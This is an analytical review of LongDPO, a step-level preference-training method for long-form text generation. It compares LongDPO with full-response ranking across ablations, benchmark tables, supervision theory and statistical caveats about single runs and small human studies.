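| Policy | Text length | Ordinary DPO (%) | Step-level loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 16k | 67.89 | 69.38 |
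| Llama, 8B | 32k | 67.79 | 68.35 |
| Qwen, 7B | 16k | 97.42 | 98.51 |
| Qwen, 7B | 32k | 83.78 | 84.95 |

The step-level loss also did better on two measures of instruction following, so it did better in all twelve comparisons, with gains of 0.5 to 2.2 points. Ping and colleagues report that both versions used the same training data. But if both had used the same partial responses and the same pairs of steps, the two losses would have been identical, and any difference would have come from chance or software details. The effect can be real only if the ordinary DPO version formed its pairs differently, and the paper doesn't describe how it formed them.

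It may have joined the chosen steps from all layers into one long answer and the rejected steps into another. Only the chosen answer would read normally, because the policy wrote each rejected step to follow the chosen text before it, not the other rejected steps. DPO could then lower the loss just by making disjointed text less likely, which a model that already writes coherently can learn easily. Alternatively, it may have used each step as a response to the request alone, without the earlier text, so that a third chapter would look like an answer that starts in the middle.

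Either way, the ablation compares two arrangements of the tree's text, one of which may be poor, so it doesn't isolate a benefit of the loss formula. For the Llama policy at 16k, the ordinary DPO version scores 67.89 and full-response ranking scores 64.99, so about two thirds of LongDPO's advantage over full-response ranking remains without the step-level loss.

### The training mix

LongDPO collects its step-level pairs from 2,500 WildChat instructions. At one pair per layer, this gives at most 10,000 pairs, compared with 2,500 from full-response ranking. LongDPO also adds pairs of complete answers from UltraFeedback and trains on these with ordinary DPO. The two kinds of data are easy to combine because a pair of complete answers is a step-level pair with an empty partial response.

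They train for 250 steps with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ that decreases along a cosine curve, and pack several texts into each sequence of up to 32,768 tokens. They don't give the number of UltraFeedback pairs, the batch size or the value of $\beta$, so a reader can't tell how often the policy saw each pair or how much of its training came from the tree. The full-response baseline also includes UltraFeedback, so the comparison is fair in this respect, but a large share of common data would make the difference between the methods look smaller.

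### Fresh trees for a changed policy

Ping and colleagues collect all their pairs before training begins, so the data stays the same as the policy changes. Suppose the policy learns from the first pairs to open chapters with a scene, and it starts to invent long conversations between the brothers. The starting policy hardly ever wrote such dialogue, so no pair in the data discourages it. Trees from the new policy would contain the dialogue, so the judge could mark it down.

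Xie and colleagues therefore work in rounds. They grow trees for a batch of requests with the current policy, train on the resulting pairs, and use the updated policy for the next batch. They support this with a theoretical argument about a request with one best answer and $n$ worse ones. Suppose a fixed sampling policy produces a certain bad answer with probability at most 0.001, while the policy in training comes to give it a probability of 60 percent. Over 50 rounds with one pair each, the chance that the bad answer never appears in the data is at least 1 − 2 × 0.001 × 50 = 90 percent. If it never appears, the policy in training can fit every pair perfectly and still give the best answer a probability of at most 40 percent.

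If the pairs come from the latest policy, an answer with a probability of 60 percent will soon appear in them. A perfect fit reduces the rejected answer's probability to zero, so each round eliminates at least one bad answer, and after more than $n + 1$ rounds only the best one remains. This is not a practical guarantee, because the number of possible 1,500-word passages is astronomical and real training never fits the pairs perfectly. The argument still shows one way fixed data can fail.

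Repeated collection helped on science questions. On ARC-Challenge, the policy reached 76.4 percent accuracy with fresh data and 70.8 percent with trees from the initial policy only. But the policy with fresh data had used 47.8 percent of the available training data and the other only 19.2 percent, so the age of the data may not explain the whole difference. On competition mathematics, accuracy was almost equal, at 32.2 and 31.9 percent. With fresh data, accuracy also rose and fell over the rounds, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the policy periodically losing knowledge when it doesn't train long enough in each round.

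Huang and Goyal's results also give mixed support to on-policy data. Their Llama 2 model had a win rate of 22.4 percent after training on its own responses and 15.9 percent after training on those of a larger Gemma model. But their Llama 3.2 model did slightly better with Gemma's responses, at 24.6 percent, than with its own, at 22.8 percent.

Xiong and colleagues use four rounds of about 3,000 prompts each. Over these rounds, their Llama-based model's average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 42.2 to 66.1 percent. They don't compare this with a single round on the same total number of prompts, so the gain may come from the step-level pairs rather than from refreshing them. Their data is also not strictly on-policy, because they store up to 50,000 pairs, including examples from earlier rounds.

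The paper describes the reference model inconsistently. In the main text, each round uses the policy from the start of that round as its reference, but the appendix describes a fixed reference from before preference training. With a fixed reference, the loss measures all changes since preference training began. Resetting the reference each round returns every margin to zero, so the policy can drift further in total. The main text and appendix also differ on whether the policy writes two or four candidates for each step.

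Another round of LongDPO would mean generating up to 82 million tokens for 2,500 instructions, even with a single pass down each tree. The policy could also learn more of the judge's biases. In experiments by Oh and colleagues, policies trained on fresh pairs from a weak judge often won more than 90 percent of that judge's comparisons, while their accuracy on standard benchmarks could fall by more than 10 points. A developer who adds rounds therefore needs to test general ability separately after each one.

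## The argument for comparing steps instead of whole responses

Ping and colleagues argue that feedback on steps is more precise than feedback on a whole answer, and that it locates the weak steps so that the policy can rewrite them. They also suggest that pairs of complete long answers may have a smaller reward margin, which would make learning harder. Written out in full, the argument for step-level pairs has four premises:

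1. With one label on a long text, training rewards and penalises passages that didn't earn it.
2. A judge assesses a short passage more accurately than a long text.
3. A shared beginning isolates the difference that matters.
4. A search reaches better text than independent sampling does.

### Credit for single passages

A simple model gives a rough estimate of how often comparing whole answers rewards the worse version of a passage. Suppose that each answer has four passages whose quality varies independently and by the same amount, and that the judge always prefers the answer with the higher total quality. The winner of two random answers then has the better version of any given passage two thirds of the time. In the other third, DPO pushes the policy towards the worse version. If the answers are 5,000 words long and have 33 passages of about 150 words each, the winner has the better version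 of a given passage only 56 percent of the time.

Even a label that is right 56 percent of the time carries information, and averaging over many pairs can show which parts of an answer deserve credit. In this model, learning which 150-word passages are good takes about ten times as many pairs as learning which quarters of an answer are good.

In mathematics, more data didn't make up for coarser labels. Lightman and colleagues trained reward models on between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, using the same large reward model to supply either step labels or outcome labels. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data. LongDPO's full-response baseline has only four answers per request, so it has much less data to average over.

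### The theory of outcome and process supervision

The averaging argument has support from reinforcement learning theory. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that outcome supervision need not be much harder than process supervision. In their setting, an answer consists of $H$ steps. At each step the policy is in a state and takes an action, which earns a hidden reward. The developer sees only the total, and looks for the step rewards $\hat r$ whose sums best fit the observed totals. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error for a policy $\pi$ is at most a constant times

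$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\ln(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

The error is the gap between the average total that $\hat r$ predicts for $\pi$ and the true average. $n$ is the number of labelled answers and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. $C_{\text{sa}}$ measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes an action in a state and how often the policy that produced the data does. If $C_{\text{sa}}$ is modest, the extra error from having only totals grows as a power of $H$ rather than exponentially.

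The proof has to rule out errors that cancel. A learned reward might score scandalous first chapters a point too high and the chapters after them a point too low, so that every total is right even though every step is wrong. But if scandalous and sober first chapters can lead to the same state, the same second chapters follow both. A single error in scoring the second chapter can't cancel two different errors in scoring the first, so some totals will be wrong and the mistake can be detected.

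This doesn't work for ordinary text, because a language model's state is everything written so far, and two different beginnings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that $C_{\text{sa}}$ then essentially becomes the ratio for complete texts, which can grow exponentially with length. Suppose training makes a particular passage ten times as likely at each of four steps. The ratio is 10 if the state is only the chapter number, but if the state is the full text, it is 10,000 for an answer with all four passages.

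Step labels have this problem too, because the guarantees for process supervision depend on the same ratio. For ordinary text, the worst-case guarantees are nearly useless for both kinds of feedback. Real models do better than the worst case because they generalise between similar texts, which $C_{\text{sa}}$ does not reflect.

The theorem also assumes that an answer's score is the sum of its step rewards. A contradiction between chapters two and four depends on both chapters, so one can assign the penalty to chapter four, where the contradiction first appears, only if the state includes the text of chapter two. The assumptions therefore conflict in long-form writing, because a compact state keeps $C_{\text{sa}}$ small but makes the sum inaccurate, while a full-text state allows an exact sum but makes $C_{\text{sa}}$ enormous.

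The other assumptions are less of a problem. The true reward must be among the candidates, which is plausible for a large neural network. The version for preference pairs requires two independent answers and Bradley-Terry labels, whereas LongDPO's baseline always chooses the best of four. That version's bound also contains a factor of $e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the range of possible total rewards. When $V$ is 3, this factor is about 400, so a developer can't use the theorem to decide how many pairs to collect.

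Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out more exactly how many answers outcome labels require. With good coverage and additive rewards, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ answers. The known minimum for step labels is on the order of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, which is smaller by a factor of $H$, or about four for LongDPO's four steps, ignoring constants. But step labeling puts $H$ labels on each answer, so at these rates the total number of labels is the same.

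Learning from outcomes can take many more answers if the score isn't a sum. Ren and Xie proved that when an answer succeeds only if every step does, as with a history that must contain no contradictions, it can require on the order of $2^H$ answers for $H$ steps. This is harmless for four steps, since their lower bound falls to zero at eight answers. It would matter if each step were a sentence, because a 5,000-word answer has about 250 sentences. But having few steps doesn't always keep the number of answers small. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a two-step problem in which the samples needed with outcome feedback grow exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward, while those needed with step feedback grow only with the square of that number.

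Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches a more pessimistic result about early steps. In this model, each later step blurs the trace that an early step leaves on the outcome, so the signal decays exponentially. Steps further from the end than a critical horizon need exponentially more data. Emadi's worked examples fit the formula

$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

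where $\Delta^2$ is the strength of the signal and $\eta$ is the share that survives each step. For 2,500 answers, a signal strength of 0.2 and an $\eta$ of 0.9, the horizon is 59 steps. If the steps were sentences, the opening of a long answer would lie far beyond it. With LongDPO's four passages, the opening is only three steps from the end, and it stays within reach unless each passage erases more than 87 percent of the signal.

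Emadi's model also fits mathematics better than essays. A checker that sees only the final answer has only indirect evidence about the first step, because every later step also affects that answer. A judge of a family history reads the first chapter directly, so the decay would apply to the opening's influence on later chapters but not to an error like a wrong date on the first page.

Outcome labels can sometimes teach a model to assess steps without any step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives conditions under which this happens in a model that writes out its thoughts before predicting whether a piece of reasoning succeeds. If accurate prediction requires checking the steps, rewarding accurate predictions also favours thoughts that check them. The effect weakens if the outcome depends only loosely on the steps, or if the model can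 predict the outcome from superficial features. Both are likely with essays, where an overall score may depend on length and layout as much as on any one passage.

### Judging a passage and judging the whole

The clearest evidence that judges do better on short texts comes from tests with planted errors. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) generated answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and inserted one false fact or piece of harmful content per 1,000 tokens. They paired each with an answer that had correct or harmless insertions in the same places. GPT-4o was fairly accurate at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, about the length of a LongDPO step, and generally did worse on longer answers. It also missed more errors in the middle of a text than at either end. A smaller model trained to output a score directly was much less sensitive to length but detected errors best near the end.

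A judge of steps may still have to read a long text, because LongDPO's formula includes all earlier passages as context. At the fourth layer, this can mean 6,144 tokens of earlier text plus 2,048 new ones, as much as a complete answer. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested four judge models on answers to questions about a document and on long reasoning problems. One of them was Llama-3.3-70B, a later relative of LongDPO's judge. Once the context reached 4,000 tokens, all four models' accuracy fell below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The context in these tests was source material, not the beginning of the text being judged, so the figures may not apply exactly to LongDPO. They still suggest that short steps help most at the first layer and help less further down the tree.

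Length also matters less for questions of taste. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared model judgements with expert ones on texts averaging 9,250 tokens. The models were less accurate on longer texts in some areas, such as scientific surveys, but not in creative writing, where some were more accurate. They agreed with people on only 51 to 64 percent of the creative writing pairs, so shortening the passages wouldn't by itself make the judges reliable.

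Some faults appear only in the whole text. A family history may spend 3,500 words on the founder's childhood and 300 on the collapse of the firm, even though every passage is good. A judge that sees the earlier text can notice repetition when it occurs, and LongDPO's memory pool can help catch some contradictions. Bad proportion is harder to detect because the judge doesn't know how much of the answer is still to come. The imbalance is obvious by the fourth layer, but all four siblings share most of it, so choosing between them can't correct it. Pairs of complete long answers would cover such faults. LongDPO mixes in complete answers from UltraFeedback, but that is a general-purpose dataset, not a collection of long-form writing.

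Judges that score whole responses can also miss when a response spends too little of its length on what the user asked. In one of Chen and Dong's examples, a 12,000-token answer about simulating an electric field in chemistry software devoted only a few sentences to the user's problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

### Siblings and independent answers

Two sibling branches in a search tree differ only in their last step, while two independent responses may differ throughout. The siblings' shared beginning cancels in the loss and gives the judge a cleaner comparison.

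A further result by Jia and colleagues supports comparing siblings. They prove that using $Q$, the expected final score after a step, as the reward for that step can favour the wrong policy. The advantage, which is $Q$ minus the expected final score before the step, doesn't have this flaw. Siblings have the same expected final score before the step, so $Q$ and the advantage rank them identically. A method that labels siblings by $Q$, as Xie and colleagues do, therefore gets the benefit of the advantage without calculating it. LongDPO doesn't fully share this benefit, because its judge scores the text so far, not the expected final result.

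The objection to comparing steps is that siblings vary less than independent answers. If all four continue the same dull opening, the policy learns to continue dull openings well but gets no example of a better plan. Only the first layer compares different openings, and a single pass down the tree continues just one of them. Extra siblings also add limited information, according to Emadi's analysis of parallel samples. If the outcomes of continuations have a correlation of 0.5, any number of them give no more information about average success than two independent samples would.

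The correlation between siblings' scores makes it easier to compare them. If two scores each have variance $v$ and their correlation is $\rho$, their difference has variance $2v(1-\rho)$, because the randomness they share cancels. Siblings are therefore useful for testing one passage against another, although they are a poor way to survey possible histories. A developer who wants to do both could use independent answers to compare plans and siblings to compare passages.

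Siblings can have a larger or smaller margin than complete answers, depending on what the judge rates. In the four-passage model, suppose quality is averaged over the text the judge rates. If the judge rates only the new passage, siblings typically differ twice as much as complete answers do. If it rates the whole text so far, siblings at the fourth layer differ only half as much as complete answers, because they share three quarters of their text. Ping and colleagues' suggestion about margins is therefore right when the judge rates only the new passage but wrong, at least in the deeper layers, when it rates the whole text so far.

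Short siblings also make side-by-side judgement easier. Huang and colleagues found that general-purpose models usually did much better when they compared all the candidates together than when they scored each one alone. GPT-4o's accuracy was 60.9 percent with the candidates together but 41.1 percent with separate scores, mostly because separate scoring produced many ties, which counted as errors. At LongDPO's deepest layer, a judge could read the shared beginning once and then all four siblings in 14,336 tokens, compared with 32,768 for four complete answers. LongDPO doesn't use this advantage because it scores its siblings separately.

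### Search and the judge's errors

A tree search selects at each layer, so it can build a strong ending onto a strong opening. Independent sampling can't combine the best opening from one answer with the best ending from another. In the four-passage model, if each passage's quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point and the judge is perfect, the best of four complete answers scores about 2.1 points above average. An answer built from the best of four passages at each layer scores about 4.1 points above average, for the same amount of generated text. The policy would need to write about 31 complete answers independently to match that score.

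These figures assume that the quality of one passage doesn't affect the next. If the best-looking opening gives away the ending, as in the auction version of the family history, choosing it makes the later passages worse and reduces the gain.

Search also selects for the judge's mistakes. Suppose half of the variation in the judge's scores comes from quality and half from error. Four rounds of selection then gain about 2.9 points from quality and 2.9 points from the judge's error. Choosing the best of four complete answers gains about 1.5 points from each. The tree still produces better text under this assumption, but it also gives the policy about twice as much of whatever the judge overrates.

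The case for comparing steps is weaker if a few passages receive extremely inflated scores, because repeated selection is likely to pick them. The search then builds every later passage on the overrated one, whereas an inflated passage affects only the answer that contains it when whole answers are compared. Using few siblings per step limits the damage, and a developer can check for it by having a different judge compare finished texts from the tree with the best of four independent answers.

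### What the same number of tokens buys

Ping and colleagues don't report how much computation LongDPO used, but the published settings allow an estimate. The figures below are for one request and assume that the search expands one node per layer and that every step reaches its maximum length.

| | Tree | Four complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| Text generated | 4 layers × 4 steps × 2,048 = 32,768 tokens | 4 × 8,192 = 32,768 tokens |
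| Judge scores | 16 | 4 |
| Preference pairs | At most 4 | 1 |
| Text in the preference pairs, without shared beginnings | 16,384 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Text the judge reads for scoring | 81,920 tokens | 32,768 tokens |

The tree's pairs contain no more new text than the single full-response pair, but they have the advantage of four labels on that text instead of one. Part of this advantage comes from the baseline's design, because four complete answers can form six pairs and LongDPO's baseline uses only one. Pairing the best answer with each of the other three would give three pairs without any extra generation or scoring, although each pair would still have a single label for 8,192 tokens.

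The judge reads two and a half times as much text for the tree, because it rereads the earlier passages with every new step. Caching those passages can avoid much of this repetition. The tree also takes longer to build than four complete answers, because the policy can write those in parallel but must wait for the judge after each layer of the tree.

Memory checks, critiques and rewrites require computation beyond the tree search. The judge can write up to seven critiques for each weak winner. If all four winners needed a rewrite, the policy would generate up to 8,192 more tokens, equal to a quarter of the tokens in the tree. With those tokens, full-response ranking could include a fifth complete answer.

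## Measured comparisons with full-response ranking

Ping and colleagues compared LongDPO with full-response ranking on two long-form writing benchmarks. Other researchers have run similar comparisons on reasoning problems, some with matched budgets. Step-level pairs performed better in most of these tests. But in long-form writing, most of the gain appeared only when LongDPO added critiques to the search.

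### Sixty writing tasks

LongBench-Write scores answers for length and quality on tasks that require up to 20,000 words. GPT-4o scores quality by rating each answer's relevance, accuracy, coherence, clarity, breadth and depth, and reading experience. Ping and colleagues sort the tasks into four groups by required length and average the group scores, so every group counts equally.

The paper doesn't state how many tasks the English version contains, but the number can be worked out from the fixed increments in the quality scores. From the shortest length group to the longest, these increments fit 17, 20, 11 and 12 tasks rated on a five-point scale. In the longest group, one extra rating point on one criterion of one answer raises the quality score by 0.35.

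| Training | Llama 8B, length | Llama 8B, quality | Qwen 7B, length | Qwen 7B, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 83.12 | 85.10 | 79.51 | 85.08 |
| Full-response ranking | 85.55 | 85.66 | 81.30 | 85.07 |
| Search without critiques | 85.45 | 86.27 | 81.77 | 85.12 |
| Full LongDPO | **87.38** | **88.28** | **83.54** | **88.54** |

Full-response ranking has a printed score of 85.55 for controlling the length of Llama's responses, but the four group scores behind it average 84.67. Search without critiques is slightly worse than ranking by the printed figure but 0.8 points better by the recalculated one.

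GPT-4o's criteria and the seven principles that LongDPO's judge uses both include accuracy, breadth and reading experience. Because the tree search selects by the judge's scores at every layer, it should gain more than ranking does on a benchmark with similar criteria. GPT-4o is a different model from the judge, though, which limits how far LongDPO can benefit from the judge's quirks.

### What search adds and what critiques add

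Search without critiques beats full-response ranking on quality by 0.6 points for Llama and 0.05 points for Qwen. Adding critiques raises quality by another 2.0 and 3.4 points, which is about three quarters of LongDPO's quality advantage with Llama and nearly all of it with Qwen. On length, critiques account for 1.9 of LongDPO's 2.7-point advantage with Llama and 1.8 of its 2.2-point advantage with Qwen, using the recalculated baseline.

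Averaging over all three rewriting thresholds barely changes the full method's quality, which is then 88.22 for Llama and 88.40 for Qwen.

If step-level pairs help because a single label is too coarse for a long text, their advantage should be largest on long tasks. These are the scores on tasks of 4,000 words or more:

| Training | Llama 8B, length | Llama 8B, quality | Qwen 7B, length | Qwen 7B, quality |
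|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 80.80 | 79.20 | 58.69 | 78.13 |
| Full-response ranking | 81.07 | 80.90 | 60.89 | 78.82 |
| Search without critiques | 83.93 | 79.51 | 63.98 | 80.20 |
| Full LongDPO | **88.25** | **85.06** | **71.14** | **85.41** |

Search without critiques controls length better than ranking here, by about three points for each policy. Quality falls by 1.4 points for Llama and rises by 1.4 for Qwen. Each quality difference amounts to four rating points across twelve answers, so neither is much evidence of a real effect.

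The full method is clearly better than ranking on the longest tasks, especially in length. But it also improves Qwen's quality by 3.7 points over ranking on tasks of under 500 words. An answer that short fits into a single step, so finer credit within the answer can't directly explain the improvement. Better text in the chosen examples could explain it, since a policy that learns to write better passages will also write better short answers.

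The scores on separate criteria aren't evidence of a single cause either. On the longest tasks, Llama gains most over ranking in coherence (8.3 points) and nothing in relevance, while Qwen gains most in accuracy (10.4 points) and nothing in coherence. If the memory pool or the step-level labels specifically affected contradictions, both policies would probably improve on the same criteria. With twelve tasks, however, a gain of 8.3 points on one criterion is again only four rating points.

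### The condition nobody tested

Two things distinguish the full method from full-response ranking: it compares steps instead of complete answers, and it rewrites weak winners with the help of critiques. Separating the two causes takes four training runs, and Ping and colleagues report three of them. The table gives quality scores for Llama and then Qwen:

| Unit of comparison | Without critiques | With critiques |
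|---|---|---|
| Complete answers | 85.66 and 85.07 | Not tested |
| Steps | 86.27 and 85.12 | 88.28 and 88.54 |

In the fourth run, the policy would write four complete answers, and the judge would score them. If the highest-scoring answer were weak, the judge would compare it with the other three and suggest improvements, and the policy would then write it again. If critiques improved complete answers as much as they improved steps, full-response ranking would reach about 87.7 for Llama and 88.5 for Qwen, and LongDPO's advantage would nearly disappear.

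Critiques may well improve complete answers less than they improve single steps. Three short suggestions give little guidance for revising an answer of 8,192 tokens. Rewriting the whole answer also risks making any good passage worse, a risk that earlier steps don't face when only one step is rewritten.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes from theory and experiments on several tasks that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen responses and comparatively little on the quality of the rejected ones. LongDPO's critiques improve only the chosen text, so this finding explains their benefit without reference to steps. It also gives a reason to expect that rewriting complete answers would help. SPaR already trains on corrected complete answers, but for instruction following rather than long-form writing.

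The baseline may also be weaker than it needs to be. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) divided sampled responses into seven levels by reward, built a preference dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings of levels, and trained on all of them. Good results depended on rejecting a response about two standard deviations below the mean reward. If rewards are normally distributed, the randomly chosen losing response that LongDPO's baseline rejects is on average only a third of a standard deviation below the mean. Even the worst of four responses is typically one standard deviation below, and reaching two would take more than 25 samples.

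These two papers disagree about how much the choice of rejected response matters, so it isn't clear how much a better choice would help. LongDPO also draws its rejected steps at random, so the comparison treats both methods alike here. But a developer choosing between the methods would want to know how well each performs with a good selection rule.

### A larger model

Ping and colleagues also trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Full-response ranking slightly lowered its length score, from 65.29 to 65.19, and its quality score, from 87.88 to 87.48. LongDPO raised them to 69.43 and 89.21. They report no run with search alone, so we can't tell whether the critiques mattered as much at this size.

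On the longest tasks, the 14B model scored 86.04 for quality with LongDPO and 80.20 with ranking, but its length score with LongDPO was only 21.50, up from 19.57 before training. Unlike the two smaller policies, it had apparently not been trained earlier to write long texts. LongDPO improved the quality of its writing but did not train it to write at the required length. LongDPO's trees may be part of the reason, because four steps of 2,048 tokens produce at most about 6,000 words.

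### Delivering every part of a long text

One task in LongGenBench, the benchmark used in the loss ablation, is to write a biologist's weekly diary that includes a visit to the farmers' market every five weeks, starting in week 10. Before preference training, the Llama policy included the visit in week 10 but wrote about a botanical garden visit in week 15 instead. After LongDPO, it included both market visits.

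Besides the completion rate, the benchmark has two measures of instruction following. STIC-1 measures how well the model follows the specific instructions, and STIC-2 measures the overall completion of those instructions. In the published results, STIC-2 is close to the completion rate multiplied by STIC-1, which suggests that instructions for missing parts count as failures in STIC-2.

| Policy | Training | Completion, 16k (%) | STIC-2, 16k (%) | Completion, 32k (%) | STIC-2, 32k (%) |
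|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Before preference training | 46.00 | 9.80 | 34.50 | 10.00 |
| Llama 8B | Full-response ranking | 64.99 | 16.29 | 65.24 | 20.39 |
| Llama 8B | Full LongDPO | **69.38** | **18.45** | **68.35** | **22.15** |
| Qwen 7B | Before preference training | **98.94** | 31.02 | 58.67 | 18.93 |
| Qwen 7B | Full-response ranking | 95.95 | 29.83 | 82.23 | 22.33 |
| Qwen 7B | Full LongDPO | 98.51 | **32.52** | **84.95** | **24.32** |

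LongDPO beats full-response ranking by 0.8 to 4.4 points on all three measures, at both lengths and with both policies. But where preference training helps a lot, full-response ranking produces most of the gain. It accounts for 19 of the 23 points that Llama gains in completion at 16k, and for 31 of the 34 points at 32k.

Completing more parts can make a model less accurate within them. At 32k, Qwen's STIC-1 fell from 33.58 before training to 29.02 with ranking and 29.86 with LongDPO. The trained models wrote many more of the required entries but followed a smaller share of the instructions within them. All the STIC-2 scores are low, and even the best model failed to carry out two thirds of the instructions.

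Ping and colleagues didn't run search without critiques on this benchmark, so the evidence that critiques provide most of the gain comes only from the 60 tasks of LongBench-Write.

### General ability and a suspicious figure

Training for long-form writing can damage other abilities. Ping and colleagues checked this with TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. TruthfulQA has two scores, and the table shows the first:

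| Policy | Training | TruthfulQA (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Before preference training | 38.43 | 63.24 | 57.70 |
| Llama 8B | Full-response ranking | 38.17 | 63.30 | 59.20 |
| Llama 8B | Full LongDPO | 40.76 | 63.67 | 61.30 |
| Qwen 7B | Before preference training | 45.29 | 74.16 | 83.78 |
| Qwen 7B | Full-response ranking | 39.29 | 63.67 | 83.85 |
| Qwen 7B | Full LongDPO | 44.92 | 74.25 | 84.08 |

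LongDPO did no noticeable harm, but full-response ranking appears to have lowered Qwen's MMLU score by 10.5 points. Ping and colleagues cite this drop as evidence for their method but don't explain it. Llama had no similar drop, and Qwen's performance in mathematics didn't decline.

The LongDPO-trained Llama has the same score, 63.67, in the same column, so the figure may be a copying error. It appears in both the preprint and the published version, and running MMLU again on the same model would show whether it is correct. Qwen's six-point fall on TruthfulQA suggests that some of the damage was real. If the MMLU fall is real too, preventing it would be one of LongDPO's larger benefits.

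### What the human readers compared

Three students with experience in language technology compared texts from the LongDPO models with texts from the same models before preference training. They judged which text was more diverse, more consistent and more informative:

| Result for LongDPO | Diversity (%) | Consistency (%) | Informativeness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 65.0 | 61.7 | 61.7 |
| Tie | 8.3 | 16.7 | 6.7 |
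| Loss | 26.7 | 21.6 | 31.6 |

Readers preferred the trained models by about two to one or better, which shows that LongDPO improved them. But this study did not include full-response ranking, which might have improved the models just as much.

The study is also small, probably with 60 comparisons, since all the percentages are multiples of 1/60 apart from rounding. On informativeness, that would mean 37 wins, 4 ties and 19 losses. If the two models were equally good, a lead of 18 or more in either direction would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time.

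Each pair of annotators agreed in only 58 to 65 percent of cases, although Ping and colleagues describe them as highly consistent. Two people who gave wins, ties and losses at random in the proportions above would agree about 48 percent of the time, so agreement of 62 percent is only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The table also gives two different values for agreement between the first and third annotators, 63.4 and 65.0 percent, which should be the same.

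### How much could be chance

Every result for LongDPO appears to come from a single training run with a fixed random seed. GPT-4o's repeated grading of the same answers doesn't measure how much the scores would vary across training runs with different seeds.

The choice of tasks also adds uncertainty. Suppose the difference between two models' quality scores on one task has a standard deviation of 12 points, which is about three rating points in total across the six criteria. The difference between their averages on LongBench-Write then has a standard error of about 1.6 points. LongDPO's advantage over ranking is 2.6 points for Llama and 3.5 for Qwen, so neither result would be conclusive alone, though their agreement strengthens the evidence. An advantage of 0.6 or 0.05 points for search without critiques would be far too small to distinguish from zero.

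LongDPO's completion rate with Llama at 32k rose from 66.96 percent in the preprint to 68.35 percent in the published version, while the baselines stayed the same. Its advantage over full-response ranking thus grew from 1.7 to 3.1 points without an explanation, which gives a rough idea of how much a result can change. The preprint figure is also lower than the 67.79 percent that the ordinary DPO version reached in the loss ablation.

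### An early test with matched computation

In 2024, Xie and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, using arithmetic and science tasks instead of writing tasks. They trained Mistral-7B on step-level pairs from their tree search and, separately, on pairs of complete solutions. For both versions, they collected fresh data as the policy changed and judged solutions by the same mixture of correct answers and self-evaluation. They set the number of complete solutions so that the two versions used comparable amounts of computation.

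| Test set | Complete solutions (%) | Step-level pairs (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.7 | 80.7 | +1.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 32.9 | 32.2 | −0.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (science exams) | 75.3 | 76.4 | +1.1 |
| AI2Science, middle school | 87.3 | 88.2 | +0.9 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 87.6 | 88.5 | +0.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 63.1 | 74.8 | +11.7 |

Without CommonsenseQA, the average advantage of step-level pairs is 0.6 points. Xie and colleagues don't explain why the results on that test set were so different. Both versions did worse on it than a model trained to answer without reasoning, which reached 79.3 percent. Xie and colleagues suggest that the base model lacked the necessary knowledge, so writing out its reasoning introduced errors. Step-level training may have prevented many of these errors, but a developer could have avoided more of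 them by leaving out the reasoning.

The paper links the near-tie on MATH to wrong labels that the search produced when it had no worked solutions. When the solutions were supplied, the step-level version's accuracy rose to 34.7 percent.

### Larger gains on long reasoning

Xiong and colleagues found a much bigger difference in 2026. Besides their main method, in which a planner guides each step, they trained ordinary policies in three ways on the same problems. One version used DPO on complete solutions and one used step-level pairs. The third used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several complete answers and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and logic:

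| Base model | DPO on complete solutions (%) | Step-level pairs (%) | GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42.0 | 47.8 | **48.4** |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 53.4 | **60.3** | 59.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 59.1 | **60.0** |

Step-level pairs beat pairs of complete solutions on every benchmark with every model. The gain was largest on AIME, the hardest mathematics test, at 10 to 12.5 points. In a repeat of the comparison with the planner on the Llama model, the average rose from 55.3 to 66.1 percent. This is strong evidence that the step-level training data was better.

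The budgets match in the number of problems, candidate solutions and training updates, but not in the computation used for labelling. To label the steps, Xiong and colleagues select four points in each solution, compare at least two candidates at each point, and estimate each candidate's value from eight completions. This requires at least 64 completions per problem, although a small model generates them on two of the benchmarks. The version that ranks complete solutions uses only four samples per problem.

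Four samples are too few for hard problems. If the policy solves a problem 10 percent of the time, all four attempts fail in 66 percent of cases. The problem then has no correct solution to pair with a wrong one, so it presumably contributes nothing to training. Sampling another 64 complete solutions would reduce the chance that all 68 fail to below 0.1 percent. Some of the gain on AIME may therefore come from the extra sampling, which complete-solution DPO could also have used.

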